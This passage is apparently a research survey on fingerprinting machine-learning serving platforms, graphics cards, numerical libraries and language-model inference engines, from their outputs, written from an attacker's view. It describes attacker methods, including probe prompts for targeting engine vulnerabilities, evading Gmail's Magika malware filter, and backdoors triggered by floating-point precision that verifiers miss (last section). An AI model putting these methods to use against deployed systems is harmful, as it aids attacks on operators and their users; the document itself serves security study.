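In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) produced boundary samples that fit into ordinary image files and extended the idea to graphics cards. They intended the methods for customers who want to check a provider's hardware, but an attacker can use them too.

Their search compares two platforms, *H* and *H*′, that run the same model. For an input *X*, let *F<sub>H</sub>*(*X*) be the scores on the first platform and *y* its label, and let *F<sub>H′</sub>*(*X*) and *y*′ be the scores and label on the second. The search changes *X* to make the following quantity as large as possible:

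*L* = ℓ(*F<sub>H</sub>*(*X*), *y*′) + ℓ(*F<sub>H′</sub>*(*X*), *y*).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores give to a label. The sum therefore grows as each platform's label becomes less likely on the other platform.

At first, both platforms give the same label, so both terms push the picture away from that label and towards the border. If both platforms cross the border in the same step, their new shared label replaces the old one in the formula, and the next step pushes the picture back. The search succeeds when only one platform has crossed. At every step, the program rounds the pixel values to whole numbers between 0 and 255, so saving the finished probe as a PNG file doesn't change them.

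The researchers found such pictures for all the number formats they compared on the same card. Operators often run models with less precise numbers to save memory and time. The researchers also found pictures that distinguish two Nvidia cards, the RTX 8000 and the A100, in five of seven formats. The search failed with the other two, both 8-bit floating-point formats, perhaps because coarse rounding removed the differences between the cards. Using 16-bit numbers similarly merged groups of processors in the 2023 study by Schlögl and colleagues. The search also failed in all seven formats for the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, which are so similar that their calculations appear to fall into the same equivalence class.

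With more than a few candidate platforms, the attacker has to compare them in pairs. *N* platforms form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 platforms require 120 searches. The attacker runs these searches in advance and then needs only the target's labels to use the resulting probes.

Labels can also depend on the numerical library. Möller and colleagues constructed valid 8-bit images that get different labels depending on which of six backends PyTorch uses: OpenBLAS, BLIS, Intel MKL, Eigen, Apple Accelerate or Nvidia cuBLAS. Such images exist even for backends that run on the same type of processor. One of the models was a two-layer network without convolutions, the kind of model for which the 2021 forensics experiments found no differences between processors. An attacker may therefore be able to identify the library behind a simple model even when the model's outputs don't identify the processor.

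The method didn't work well for language models. Text can't be changed in steps as small as one grey level in a pixel, and Zhang and colleagues found the search unstable. The search also has to hold the model's intermediate results in memory, which rules out large models on most equipment. The researchers used the scores instead.

### A classifier trained on the bits of scores

Their second method looks for patterns in how a platform's scores are written in binary. The program splits each 32-bit score into its sign, exponent and fraction and treats each part as a whole number, which makes a difference in the last bit easier for a classifier to use. For example, 1 and 1.0000001 have the same sign and exponent, but their fractions are 0 and 1. For small models, the researchers used the individual bits instead.

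To collect scores from a language model, they asked it to continue a list of random words. Many words fit about equally well as the next item, so the highest scores are close together. In several experiments, they recorded the 256 highest scores at each position and combined four replies into one training example. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to identify the configuration that produced each example.

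| What the classifier had to identify | Options | Accuracy (per cent) | Chance (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card, number format and attention software | 18 | 83.9 | 5.6 |
| The same three, and how the work is divided among cards, in models served with SGLang | 16 | 99.1 | 6.3 |
| Number format, on models unseen in training | 4 | 22.7 to 60.3 | 25 |

The first experiment used 256 requests and covered three graphics cards, two number formats and three ways of computing attention. The classifier's accuracy averaged 83.9 per cent. It recognised all nine configurations that used the bfloat16 format without a mistake, but its accuracy was between 64 and 74 per cent for the nine that used float16. Both formats use 16 bits, but bfloat16 keeps fewer digits and so makes larger rounding errors, which probably explains why its configurations were easier to recognise.

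The second experiment was closer to a real service. The researchers rented servers with several graphics cards, ran the model with SGLang and its usual optimisations, and sent their requests through a standard programming interface. This test used two types of card instead of three and different attention software, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that SGLang makes a system easier to identify. In another test, the method reached 96.4 per cent accuracy on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Amazon.

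In both experiments in the table, the attacker has a copy of the target's model. The third row shows the results without one. The researchers trained the classifier on some language models, tested it on others, and used it to identify only the number format, which should be easier than identifying the card. Accuracy was 53.8 per cent for one version of Alibaba's Qwen model and 60.3 per cent for another. The training set included other Qwen models, which may have helped. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had no close relative in the training set, and accuracy fell to 22.7 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The classifier recognised one of the four formats most of the time and the other three almost never. An attacker who doesn't know the model can therefore learn very little this way.

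The method also needs scores, which chatbots generally don't return.

### Accuracy on familiar inputs

For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same examples they had used for training. They justify this by saying that an attacker would send the target the same pictures. This is reasonable if a platform always gives the same scores for the same picture, because the attacker then only has to look up a recorded answer.

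However, a classifier can get a perfect result in such a test without finding a pattern typical of the hardware. If each example consists of ten pictures with ten 32-bit scores each, it has 3,200 bits. A linear classifier with that many features can usually separate a thousand examples perfectly, even with randomly assigned card names. The classifier in the test may therefore have memorised details that will change when the operator restarts the service or handles more requests at once. This is a concern with graphics cards, since Schlögl and colleagues found in 2023 that scores computed on them can vary between runs.

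The classifier distinguished the A100 from the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti with 100 per cent accuracy, but couldn't tell the two RTX cards apart. That failure doesn't rule out memorisation, because no classifier can separate identical scores. A more convincing test would use scores recorded on a different day, on a second card of the same type, and while the server was handling other requests.

### The effect of batch size

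A server often processes several requests together in a batch. Larger batches produce larger matrices, which a numerical library may process differently, so the same request can get slightly different scores depending on how many others are in its batch. An outsider usually can't see the batch size, and on a busy service it may change from moment to moment.

Zhang and colleagues found that batch size had a large effect on scores, and that an attacker needed reference data for the target's batch size. Some of their border pictures worked at several batch sizes, but none worked at all of them, so an attacker would have to prepare separate probes or recordings for each common size.

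Wimbauer and colleagues got somewhat better results for the attacker in a later experiment, in which they trained a classifier on a language model's text replies at batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128, then tested it at 256. The classifier identified which of three graphics cards was in use with 97 per cent accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, 85 per cent for Llama-3.2 and 68 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Training on several batch sizes evidently helps the classifier handle a new one, although its accuracy had been perfect for all three models when the batch size stayed the same.

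Varying the batch size can itself produce a fingerprint of the hardware. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) wanted to encrypt a model with a key that only approved hardware could compute, so that a stolen copy wouldn't run elsewhere. One of their programs feeds the same numbers through a small network in batches of different sizes and records how far each result differs from the first. It then converts the list of differences into a short code using a hash function, which gives a completely different code if even one bit changes. The code can distinguish graphics cards only because batch size affects the arithmetic.

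### How far an outsider can narrow down the version

Clifford and colleagues ran their program with many combinations of graphics card, PyTorch version and CUDA version (CUDA is Nvidia's software for computing on its cards). The RTX A6000, which has the most entries in their results, produced three different fingerprints, represented by letters below.

| PyTorch | CUDA | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
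| 1.9 | 11.1 | A |
| 1.13 | 11.7 | B |
| 2.0 | 11.8 | B |
| 2.1 | 11.8 | C |
| 2.1 | 12.1 | C |
| 2.2.0 | 12.1 | C |
| 2.2.1 | 12.1 | C |

Upgrading PyTorch from 2.0 to 2.1 changed the fingerprint even though CUDA stayed at 11.8, while upgrading CUDA from 11.8 to 12.1 with PyTorch 2.1 had no effect. The cause was therefore probably PyTorch itself or another component that came with it. The larger jump from PyTorch 1.13 to 2.2.0 changed the fingerprint on all 16 types of card tested.

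An attacker also has to know which card produced the result to interpret it. The A40 and RTX 3090 Ti matched the RTX A6000, producing fingerprint B with PyTorch 1.13 and fingerprint C with 2.2.0. The ordinary RTX 3090 had its own fingerprint, although it uses the same chip design as the A6000. The RTX A4000 and RTX 4000 Ada shared a fingerprint under PyTorch 1.13 but not under 2.2.0, so a software update can let an attacker distinguish cards that previously looked the same.

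These results show what someone can learn by running a chosen program on the machine and reading every digit of its output. An outsider sees only what the deployed model returns, which may hide some of these differences. Two versions with the same fingerprint may still give different results on other calculations.

The evidence from models themselves is less encouraging for an attacker. Zhang and colleagues ran a ResNet-18 on an RTX 8000 with several CUDA versions, keeping everything else the same, and could measure no difference. In their forensics experiments, Schlögl and colleagues found that all the TensorFlow releases they tried on ordinary processors gave equivalent results, going back to one they call 1.1.15, presumably a misprint for 1.15.

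The other studies distinguished one product from another, but they don't show whether an attacker can tell an old release from a new one, because they didn't vary the version. The 2023 study of 75 platforms used a single release of TensorFlow, Möller and colleagues tested one version of each numerical library, and Wimbauer and colleagues tested one version of each serving engine.

As with JPEG decoders, an attacker could at best narrow the software to a range of versions. For example, fingerprint C from an RTX A6000 would suggest PyTorch 2.1 or later, but the attacker couldn't tell from it whether the operator had installed a fix released in version 2.2.1.

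## Identifying the serving software of a language model from its text

Chatbots usually return only text, so a rounding difference is visible only if it changes a word. This can happen whenever the model's top two choices for the next word are nearly tied.

### How rounding changes a word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

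*p<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup>.

The temperature *T* controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero, the serving engine always takes the token with the highest score. If only two tokens have a realistic chance, the probability of choosing the first is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*g*/*T*</sup>), where *g* is the first token's score minus the second's.

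Wimbauer and colleagues published the probabilities for their World Cup question to four decimal places. The gaps in the last column follow from the formula with *T* = 1.

| Serving engine | Attention software | Graphics card | Probability of "Yes" | Score of "Yes" minus score of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.3775 | −0.5 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.4999 | 0 |
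| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.5622 | 0.25 |

The gaps are probably round numbers because the model ran in the bfloat16 format, which stores only seven binary digits after the leading 1. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. A tiny difference in a sum can therefore change which of these numbers a score is rounded to, and two scores can be exactly equal. When they are, the engine's rule for ties decides the token. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that PyTorch picks the token that comes first in the vocabulary, while the engine LMDeploy may pick either one.

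The last two systems in the table differ only in their engine, and that difference changed the probability by six percentage points. The first two differ in both attention software and graphics card, so the example can't show which mattered more.

Rounding has little effect when the model is confident. If it widens the gap between two tokens' logits by 0.125, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.53, but one of 0.99 rises only to 0.991. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Nvidia and Huawei chips, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably with the other requests in the batch, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less.

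Once one token changes, the rest of the reply can change too, because the model chooses each token based on the text so far. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In total, there were 80 different replies.

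All 1,000 replies came from the same model and software, but they differed because the server's load kept changing the batch size. An attacker therefore has to distinguish this kind of variation within one system from differences between systems.

### How much the text varies between systems

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how hardware and batch size affect replies at temperature zero. They ran four models with vLLM on 12 configurations, combining two types of Nvidia card, two or four cards, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. One was a reasoning model from DeepSeek, which writes out long working before it answers. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, its text differed between configurations on over 90 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 maths questions. With 32-bit numbers, it differed on only 2.2 per cent.

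In one example, the model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another configuration, each word had a probability of about 46.65 per cent, and the engine output "have". The gap between their scores fell from 0.125 to zero, the same kind of step as in the World Cup example.

The variation was large enough to affect test results. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems worth about 3.3 percentage points each, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 configurations. On MATH500, the standard deviation was only 1.04 points. The length of the model's AIME'24 answers varied by about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning. Longer replies give an attacker more chances to see a difference, but they also contain more noise, because batch size causes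 some of the differences.

Yuan and colleagues used one engine throughout. Pape and colleagues compared five engines with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library, using the same graphics card and batch size. Changing only the engine shifted the DeepSeek model's score on a set of school maths problems by up to 16.6 percentage points. With the Ollama engine, 27 per cent of the model's answers differed from those it gave with the reference program.

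The largest differences came from Ollama's defaults rather than from rounding. Ollama penalized repeated words by default, and it added a hidden start-of-text token to the prompt even when the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. Turning off the repetition penalty raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.35. An attacker can probably detect such defaults more easily than rounding, but an operator can change the penalty with one setting. Smaller differences from rounding remained after the researchers had matched the settings.

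### Prompts for different stages of the computation

Wimbauer and colleagues designed four sets of prompts to expose differences between serving engines at various stages of a reply. An engine first processes the whole prompt (prefill) and stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. It then generates the reply token by token (decoding). Many engines split a long prompt into chunks during prefill. They can also reuse the stored results when a new text begins the same way as an earlier one.

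These shortcuts change how the engine groups its sums. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with 128 tokens and blocks of 32. Processing all the tokens together takes four blocks. If 80 tokens are already in the cache and the engine handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. Adding the five partial sums can give a different rounding error than adding four.

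| Task for the model | Number of prompts | Stage it exercises | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an unusual string of characters from a text | 1,700 | Decoding | Whether the reply contained the string |
| Answer a yes-or-no question | 5,000 | Prefill | Whether the reply began with "yes" |
| Find a number hidden in a long text | 150 | Prefill in chunks | Whether the reply contained the number |
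| Repeat a word or sentence 100 times | 100 | Reuse of the cache | The number of repetitions, as a share of 100 |

A yes-or-no question isolates prefill because the reply needs only one token. This doesn't work for a reasoning model, which generates many tokens before it answers.

The answers to all the prompts form a list of 6,950 numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers used these lists to train random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained one to identify the engine, one for the attention software and one for the graphics card.

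The four engines were vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy. They work with different attention software, which gave ten usable pairs of engine and attention software. The researchers ran each pair on an Nvidia H100, A100 and L4. They tested three fairly small models on each of the resulting 30 configurations: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-4B.

### Perfect accuracy at temperature zero

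At temperature zero, the classifiers identified every component correctly for all three models. The researchers then removed unnecessary prompts and found that as few as 113 were enough. About ten prompts identified the engine reliably, while the attention software and graphics card took close to 100. The best mix of prompts depended on the model. Llama-3.2 needed almost only yes-or-no questions, while Qwen3-4B needed more of the long texts than the other models.

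In theory, five yes-or-no answers could distinguish 30 configurations. The much larger number suggests that most prompts separate only a few configurations from the rest, or that many prompts separate the same ones.

The test conditions made the perfect score easier to achieve. Wimbauer and colleagues acknowledge that at temperature zero the classifier only has to look up recorded answers. They also sent every prompt at the same position in a batch, which removed a source of variation that an attacker can't control. Still, the result shows that no two of the 30 configurations gave the same answers to all the prompts, so each was alone in its equivalence class, to use the term applied to JPEG decoders.

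The test with an unfamiliar batch size better shows what an attacker could achieve. The classifiers had to identify the engine and the attention software as well as the graphics card. They identified the engine correctly in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the attention software in 77 to 97 per cent.

An operator can remove the effect of batch size with programs that always add numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab used such programs, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. However, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the results of these programs still depend on the type of graphics card. Repeatable answers could therefore make the hardware easier to identify.

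### Accuracy when the model picks words at random

Most chat services use a temperature above zero so that their replies vary. Wimbauer and colleagues tested three such temperatures, sending each prompt 50 times and combining the results. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

| Component | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | 100 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
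| Attention software | 100 | 71 | 58 | 46 |
| Graphics card | 100 | 78 | 59 | 58 |

The World Cup question shows why accuracy falls. With a score gap of 0.25, the TensorRT-LLM system would answer "Yes" every time at temperature zero, 70 per cent of the time at 0.3, and 57 per cent at 0.9. The system with tied scores would answer "Yes" half the time at both higher temperatures. An attacker who asks 50 times can estimate these shares with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 70 per cent from 50, but not 57 from 50. Other prompts can provide more evidence, though each becomes less informative as the temperature rises.

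This doesn't explain why, for Qwen3-4B, accuracy in identifying the engine rose from 74 per cent at temperature 0.3 to 85 per cent at 0.9. Accuracy also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. At 0.9, the classifier identified the engine behind Qwen2.5-7B in 88 per cent of cases but the engine behind Llama-3.2 in only 57 per cent.

The attacker also needs many more queries. Sending 113 prompts 50 times each takes 5,650 messages. Accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 repetitions, so about 1,100 to 2,300 messages might be enough, though a limit on messages per user could still get in the way. Most of the work is collecting replies from the reference systems. Training used 768 replies per prompt from each of 30 configurations, or about 2.6 million replies for the 113 prompts, all at a single temperature.

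All these results assume that the attacker knows the temperature. When the temperature differed between training and testing, accuracy fell to between 38 and 49 per cent for the engine, 30 and 38 for the attention software, and 34 and 42 for the graphics card. In the example above, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the share of "Yes" answers from 70 to 57 per cent, a drop that a classifier could easily attribute to a different system.

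Wimbauer and colleagues give the accuracy of random guessing as 17 per cent for the attention software, because there are six kinds. But FlashInfer appears in 9 of the 30 configurations, so always guessing FlashInfer would be right 30 per cent of the time if all configurations were equally common. With the wrong temperature, the classifier for attention software was therefore hardly better than always guessing FlashInfer, and the one for graphics cards was only slightly better than chance (33 per cent).

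An attacker can often avoid this problem. Operators tend to leave the temperature at its default, and the attacker can estimate it by repeating a prompt and seeing how much the replies vary. Many APIs also let customers set the temperature to zero, although users of a chat website usually can't.

### What changes on a real service

The attacker has to identify the model first. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how to check a model's identity from single-token answers, using at most a few hundred output tokens, but the method requires access to a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Earlier text in a conversation can also distort the results of such tests. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that when one model takes over a conversation from another, it imitates the earlier model's style. When a DeepSeek model replaced Claude Sonnet partway through, a text classifier's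 detection score fell from 0.97 to 0.72. An attacker can start a new conversation, but can't remove the operator's hidden instructions.

Those instructions matter for identifying the engine too, because any extra text changes the model's calculations and can turn a near-tie into a clear choice. Wimbauer and colleagues tried three typical sets of instructions, for a writing tutor, a travel guide and a personal trainer. Accuracy stayed at about 99.7 per cent at temperature zero when the attacker knew the instructions. They didn't test an attacker who had recovered only part of the instructions.

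Next, the attacker needs reference systems for the likely configurations. In January 2026, Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines and services for running language models, 121 of which users can run themselves. Wimbauer and colleagues tested only four, but they simulated proprietary components by leaving one engine, kind of attention software or card out of the classifiers' training data. The classifiers could still identify some of the remaining components, most reliably the engine.

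*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also notes that real deployments often combine different software and several types of graphics card. If an attacker's messages go to machines with different configurations, the combined answers may not match any reference system. Wimbauer and colleagues tested one configuration at a time.

There is better evidence that commercial services produce the near-ties the method depends on. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sent very short prompts to 131 commercial endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider. They sent each prompt three times at the lowest temperature and looked for prompts whose replies began differently. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one such prompt for 76 per cent of the endpoints, or 78 per cent if they included reasoning models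 that cost more to query.

Near-ties tended to occur on the same prompts across providers of the same model, but different models shared almost none of these prompts beyond chance. An attacker would therefore need a new set of prompts for each model. Chauvin and colleagues used their prompts to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice that the provider had switched to another model. The method detects changes but doesn't identify the software.

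As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the experiments by Wimbauer and colleagues. The closest follow-up, *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (Radway, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), is still in progress. It reports that five popular engines also differ in ways that don't depend on rounding.

### Why the engine's name is useful

A published security hole usually affects only certain versions of one engine. Wimbauer and colleagues cite three from 2026, two in vLLM and one in SGLang, that could let an attacker run their own code on the server. All three rate at least 8.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

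As with image decoders, an attacker may not be able to tell from the output whether the operator has installed a patch. An unrelated update could also change the model's arithmetic and make the attacker's recorded answers useless.

Attackers can often learn the engine and its version more easily by sending the server a request for them. In October 2026, the fraud-prevention company Vectoral set up 14 decoy servers that imitated badly protected installations of vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM (a program that passes requests on to models). Lenhard (2026) reports in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* that the decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three quarters were attempts to find out what the server was running, such as requests for the software version or a list of models. Only about 6 per cent of the internet addresses sent a request to generate text. A properly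 protected service doesn't answer version requests from outsiders, so an attacker would have more reason to analyse the model's replies, which is slower.

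## How much the knowledge improves an attack

Fingerprinting a system costs an attacker time and queries. The effort is worthwhile only if four premises are true:

- The attack depends on details of the implementation.
- The attacker doesn't already know those details.
- Probes can reveal them.
- Probing costs less than attacking without the knowledge.

Image-scaling attacks clearly depend on the target's software, because a picture hidden for one resizer does not appear when the system uses a different one. Other attacks vary widely in how much they depend on the pipeline.

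### The cost of ignoring a preprocessor

Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 image classifier with and without a preprocessor in front of it. They used hard-label attacks, which look for the smallest change to a picture that alters its label, and allowed 5,000 queries per picture. They measured the size of a change as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

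The table shows the average change the HopSkipJump attack needed after the researchers tuned its settings for each case. Without a preprocessor, the average was 3.6.

| Preprocessor | Attacker ignores it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 512 to 224 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Bicubic, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
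| Bilinear, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits per colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The sevenfold loss in the paper's abstract comes from nearest-neighbour resizing with the attack's default settings, where the uninformed attack needed a change of 28.5. Better settings alone reduced this to 16.5, and knowing the resizer reduced it to 3.7.

Most of the pixels that the uninformed attack changes are ones the resizer skips. When nearest-neighbour interpolation shrinks a picture from 1024 to 224 pixels, only one pixel in 21 reaches the model. If the attack changes all pixels about equally, it changes 21 times as many as it has to. Since √21 is about 4.6, the total change should be 4.6 times as large as without a resizer, which matches the increase from 3.6 to 16.5. For the crop, the same calculation predicts a factor of 1.14, close to the measured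 1.17.

This calculation also shows that the loss depends on how it is measured. A change of 3.6 in a 224-pixel picture and a change of 16.5 in a 1024-pixel picture both come to about 2.4 grey levels per pixel value, so the uninformed attack may be no more visible than an attack on the bare model. Gao and colleagues, who adjusted for picture size, found that adding a resizer made the uninformed attack slightly more successful. In both studies, knowing the resizer made the necessary change much smaller.

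An informed attacker can avoid a resizer altogether. They shrink the picture themselves and send the small version, which the service's resizer leaves unchanged, so the attack runs as if it had direct access to the model. Afterwards, they calculate the smallest change to the large picture that produces the small adversarial one. If the matrix *M* describes the resizing, *x* is the large picture, *z* the small one and *z*′ its adversarial version, the answer is

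*x*′ = *x* + *M*<sup>+</sup>(*z*′ − *z*),

where *M*<sup>+</sup> is the pseudo-inverse of *M*, which picks the smallest of the many possible solutions. Bilinear and bicubic interpolation mix several pixels, so the attacker has to change more of the large picture, and some of the loss remains.

Rounding and compression need a different method, because the attacker can't move freely among pictures that have already been rounded. Instead, the attacker applies the preprocessor to each trial picture before sending it, which directs the search towards changes that survive preprocessing. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that routine compression can considerably weaken adversarial inputs, but in the table the informed attacker needed less change with JPEG compression than without it. This is probably because rounding can enlarge a well-chosen change. With 4 bits per colour, neighbouring values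 are 17 grey levels apart, so raising a pixel by one level can make it round up to the next value, which raises the model's input by 17 levels.

### When the gain is smaller

Knowing the resizer helps less when the uploaded picture is smaller. For pictures of 256 pixels, the attack on nearest-neighbour resizing needed a change of 3.9 without this knowledge and 3.4 with it. With bilinear interpolation at this size, shrinking the picture first was worse than ignoring the resizer, needing a change of 6.1 compared with 5.1. The method for rounding and compression needed only 3.4. Knowing about a preprocessor that discards almost nothing, such as JPEG at quality 100, didn't help an attacker who wanted a particular wrong label.

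Knowing the preprocessing also helped less when several steps were combined. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a common sequence that shrinks a picture from 1024 to 256 pixels, crops it to 224 and rounds the values to 8 bits. They used QEBA, another hard-label attack, to obtain a particular wrong label. The informed attack needed a change of 97.9, a fifth less than the 122.4 needed by the uninformed one. With nearest-neighbour resizing alone, the figures were 19.4 and 90.5. The method of Gao and colleagues, which also uses knowledge of the pipeline, needed a change of 144.9 for the full sequence, more than the uninformed attack.

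The gain also varied with the classifier. It was about fourfold for an EfficientNetV2 with nearest-neighbour resizing, and twofold for DeiT3, a transformer model, with JPEG compression. These figures don't separate the effect of the model from that of the preprocessor.

In face recognition systems, a detector first finds the face and crops the picture around it, and this step matters far more to an attack than resizing. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, altered photographs so that a system would no longer match them to other pictures of the same person. They had full access to the recognition model but varied the detector and resizer. When the attack and the system used the same detector, nearly every altered photograph worked. But the LowKey attack, prepared for the Centerface detector, succeeded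 only 22 per cent of the time against a system that used OpenCV's detector. Other detectors crop faces so similarly that guessing the wrong one made almost no difference.

The resizing method hardly affected the results, because the noise pattern looked much the same whichever method shrank it. One attack, MIM, failed when the researchers prepared it with nearest-neighbour interpolation, but it also failed against a system using that same method, so mismatched resizing methods weren't the cause. An attacker studying such a system would do better to ignore the resizing method and identify the detector.

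### Hidden offsets in a malware filter

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to recognise the type of an attachment and send it to a suitable malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make Magika mistake one file type for another, so that a malicious file would reach the wrong scanner.

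Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. An attacker who has the model and knows these positions can place every change in the bytes it reads. Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika about 90 per cent of the time, and changing 13 was enough when the file also had to keep working.

The researchers then tested a filter that takes its bytes from slightly different positions that the attacker doesn't know. The attacker trains a substitute model and prepares a file that fools it, hoping that the file will also fool the real filter. Hiding the positions greatly reduced the success rate when the attacker used a single substitute. The attacker could overcome this by training many substitutes with random positions and preparing a file that fools them all. The experiment used up to 4,096 substitutes, and with enough of them the success rate rose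 above 90 per cent.

The attacker could also send probe files whose contents were shifted by various amounts and use the answers to narrow down the positions. The attack then needed fewer substitutes, though it still took more effort than attacking a filter with known positions. In this direct comparison, probing took less effort than guessing.

Google's Gmail filter now scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network processes them. An attacker can't find this key by trying a short list of possibilities. Against this version, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 per cent of the time.

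### Inputs that split the backends

A numerical library changes a score far less than a resizer does, but an attacker can still build an input around the difference. Möller and colleagues call an input a Chimera example if the same model gives it a different label on every backend considered. If *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h<sub>n</sub>* are the labels from *n* backends, the input *x* has to satisfy

*h<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) ≠ *h<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) for all *i* ≠ *j*.

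The input also has to be valid for the system, so each pixel in a picture must be a whole grey level. This makes the search much harder, because a change of one grey level is far larger than a rounding error.

The search first moves a picture close to the border between two classes, using a single backend. It then gives each backend *i* a different target label *y<sub>i</sub>* and tries to minimise

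ℓ(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), *y*<sub>1</sub>) + … + ℓ(*f<sub>n</sub>*(*x*), *y<sub>n</sub>*),

where *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) are the scores on backend *i*, and ℓ is small when they favour the target label. Each backend pulls the picture towards its own label. The backends are so similar that these pulls largely cancel, which keeps the picture near the border until, with luck, it lands where the labels differ. At every step, the program rounds the picture to valid grey levels before working out the next change.

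Möller and colleagues ran the search on pairs of backends, starting from 1,024 pictures per pair for the two smaller collections and 128 for ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of starting pictures that led to a Chimera example.

| Pictures | Model | Two CPU backends | cuBLAS and a CPU backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Two layers, no convolutions | 16 to 22 | 17 to 24 |
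| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 9 to 18 | 95 to 96 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNetV2-S | 27 to 44 | 100 |

PyTorch appears to use the same convolution code with all the CPU backends, so only the other layers can produce differences between them. It uses separate code on a graphics card, which explains the jump for the two convolutional models. The search also worked much better than Schlögl and colleagues' earlier method for finding boundary samples. In Möller and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the earlier method succeeded for 1.4 per cent of pictures between CPU backends and 67 per cent when one backend was cuBLAS.

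The attacker needs full access to the model and must run it on every backend involved. The researchers processed one picture at a time because batch size changes the rounding. Between CPU backends, the region where the labels differ was rarely more than 100 ULP wide, so a server that batches requests could easily give a different result.

A Chimera example is useful when an attacker wants two systems to disagree, for instance so that a picture is classified as harmless on a reviewer's laptop but not on the production server. The attacker then has to know both backends. An attacker who only wants a wrong label can instead push an ordinary adversarial input well past the decision boundary, where every backend gives the same wrong answer.

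### Models built to misbehave in one environment

Some attackers can alter the model itself, for example by publishing a manipulated copy for others to download. They can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates, and use the victim's software or hardware as the trigger.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such backdoors to make verifiers give wrong results in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network gives the same label to every input within a certain distance of a given one. The proof treats the network as an exact mathematical formula, but a deployed network rounds its calculations.

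The researchers added the calculation 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Rounding makes the result 0 with 32-bit numbers, but it is 1 with 64-bit numbers. The result switches a backdoor in the network on or off. In one version, the network recognised 98.11 per cent of digits with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers. None of the ten verifier configurations in the study detected the backdoor.

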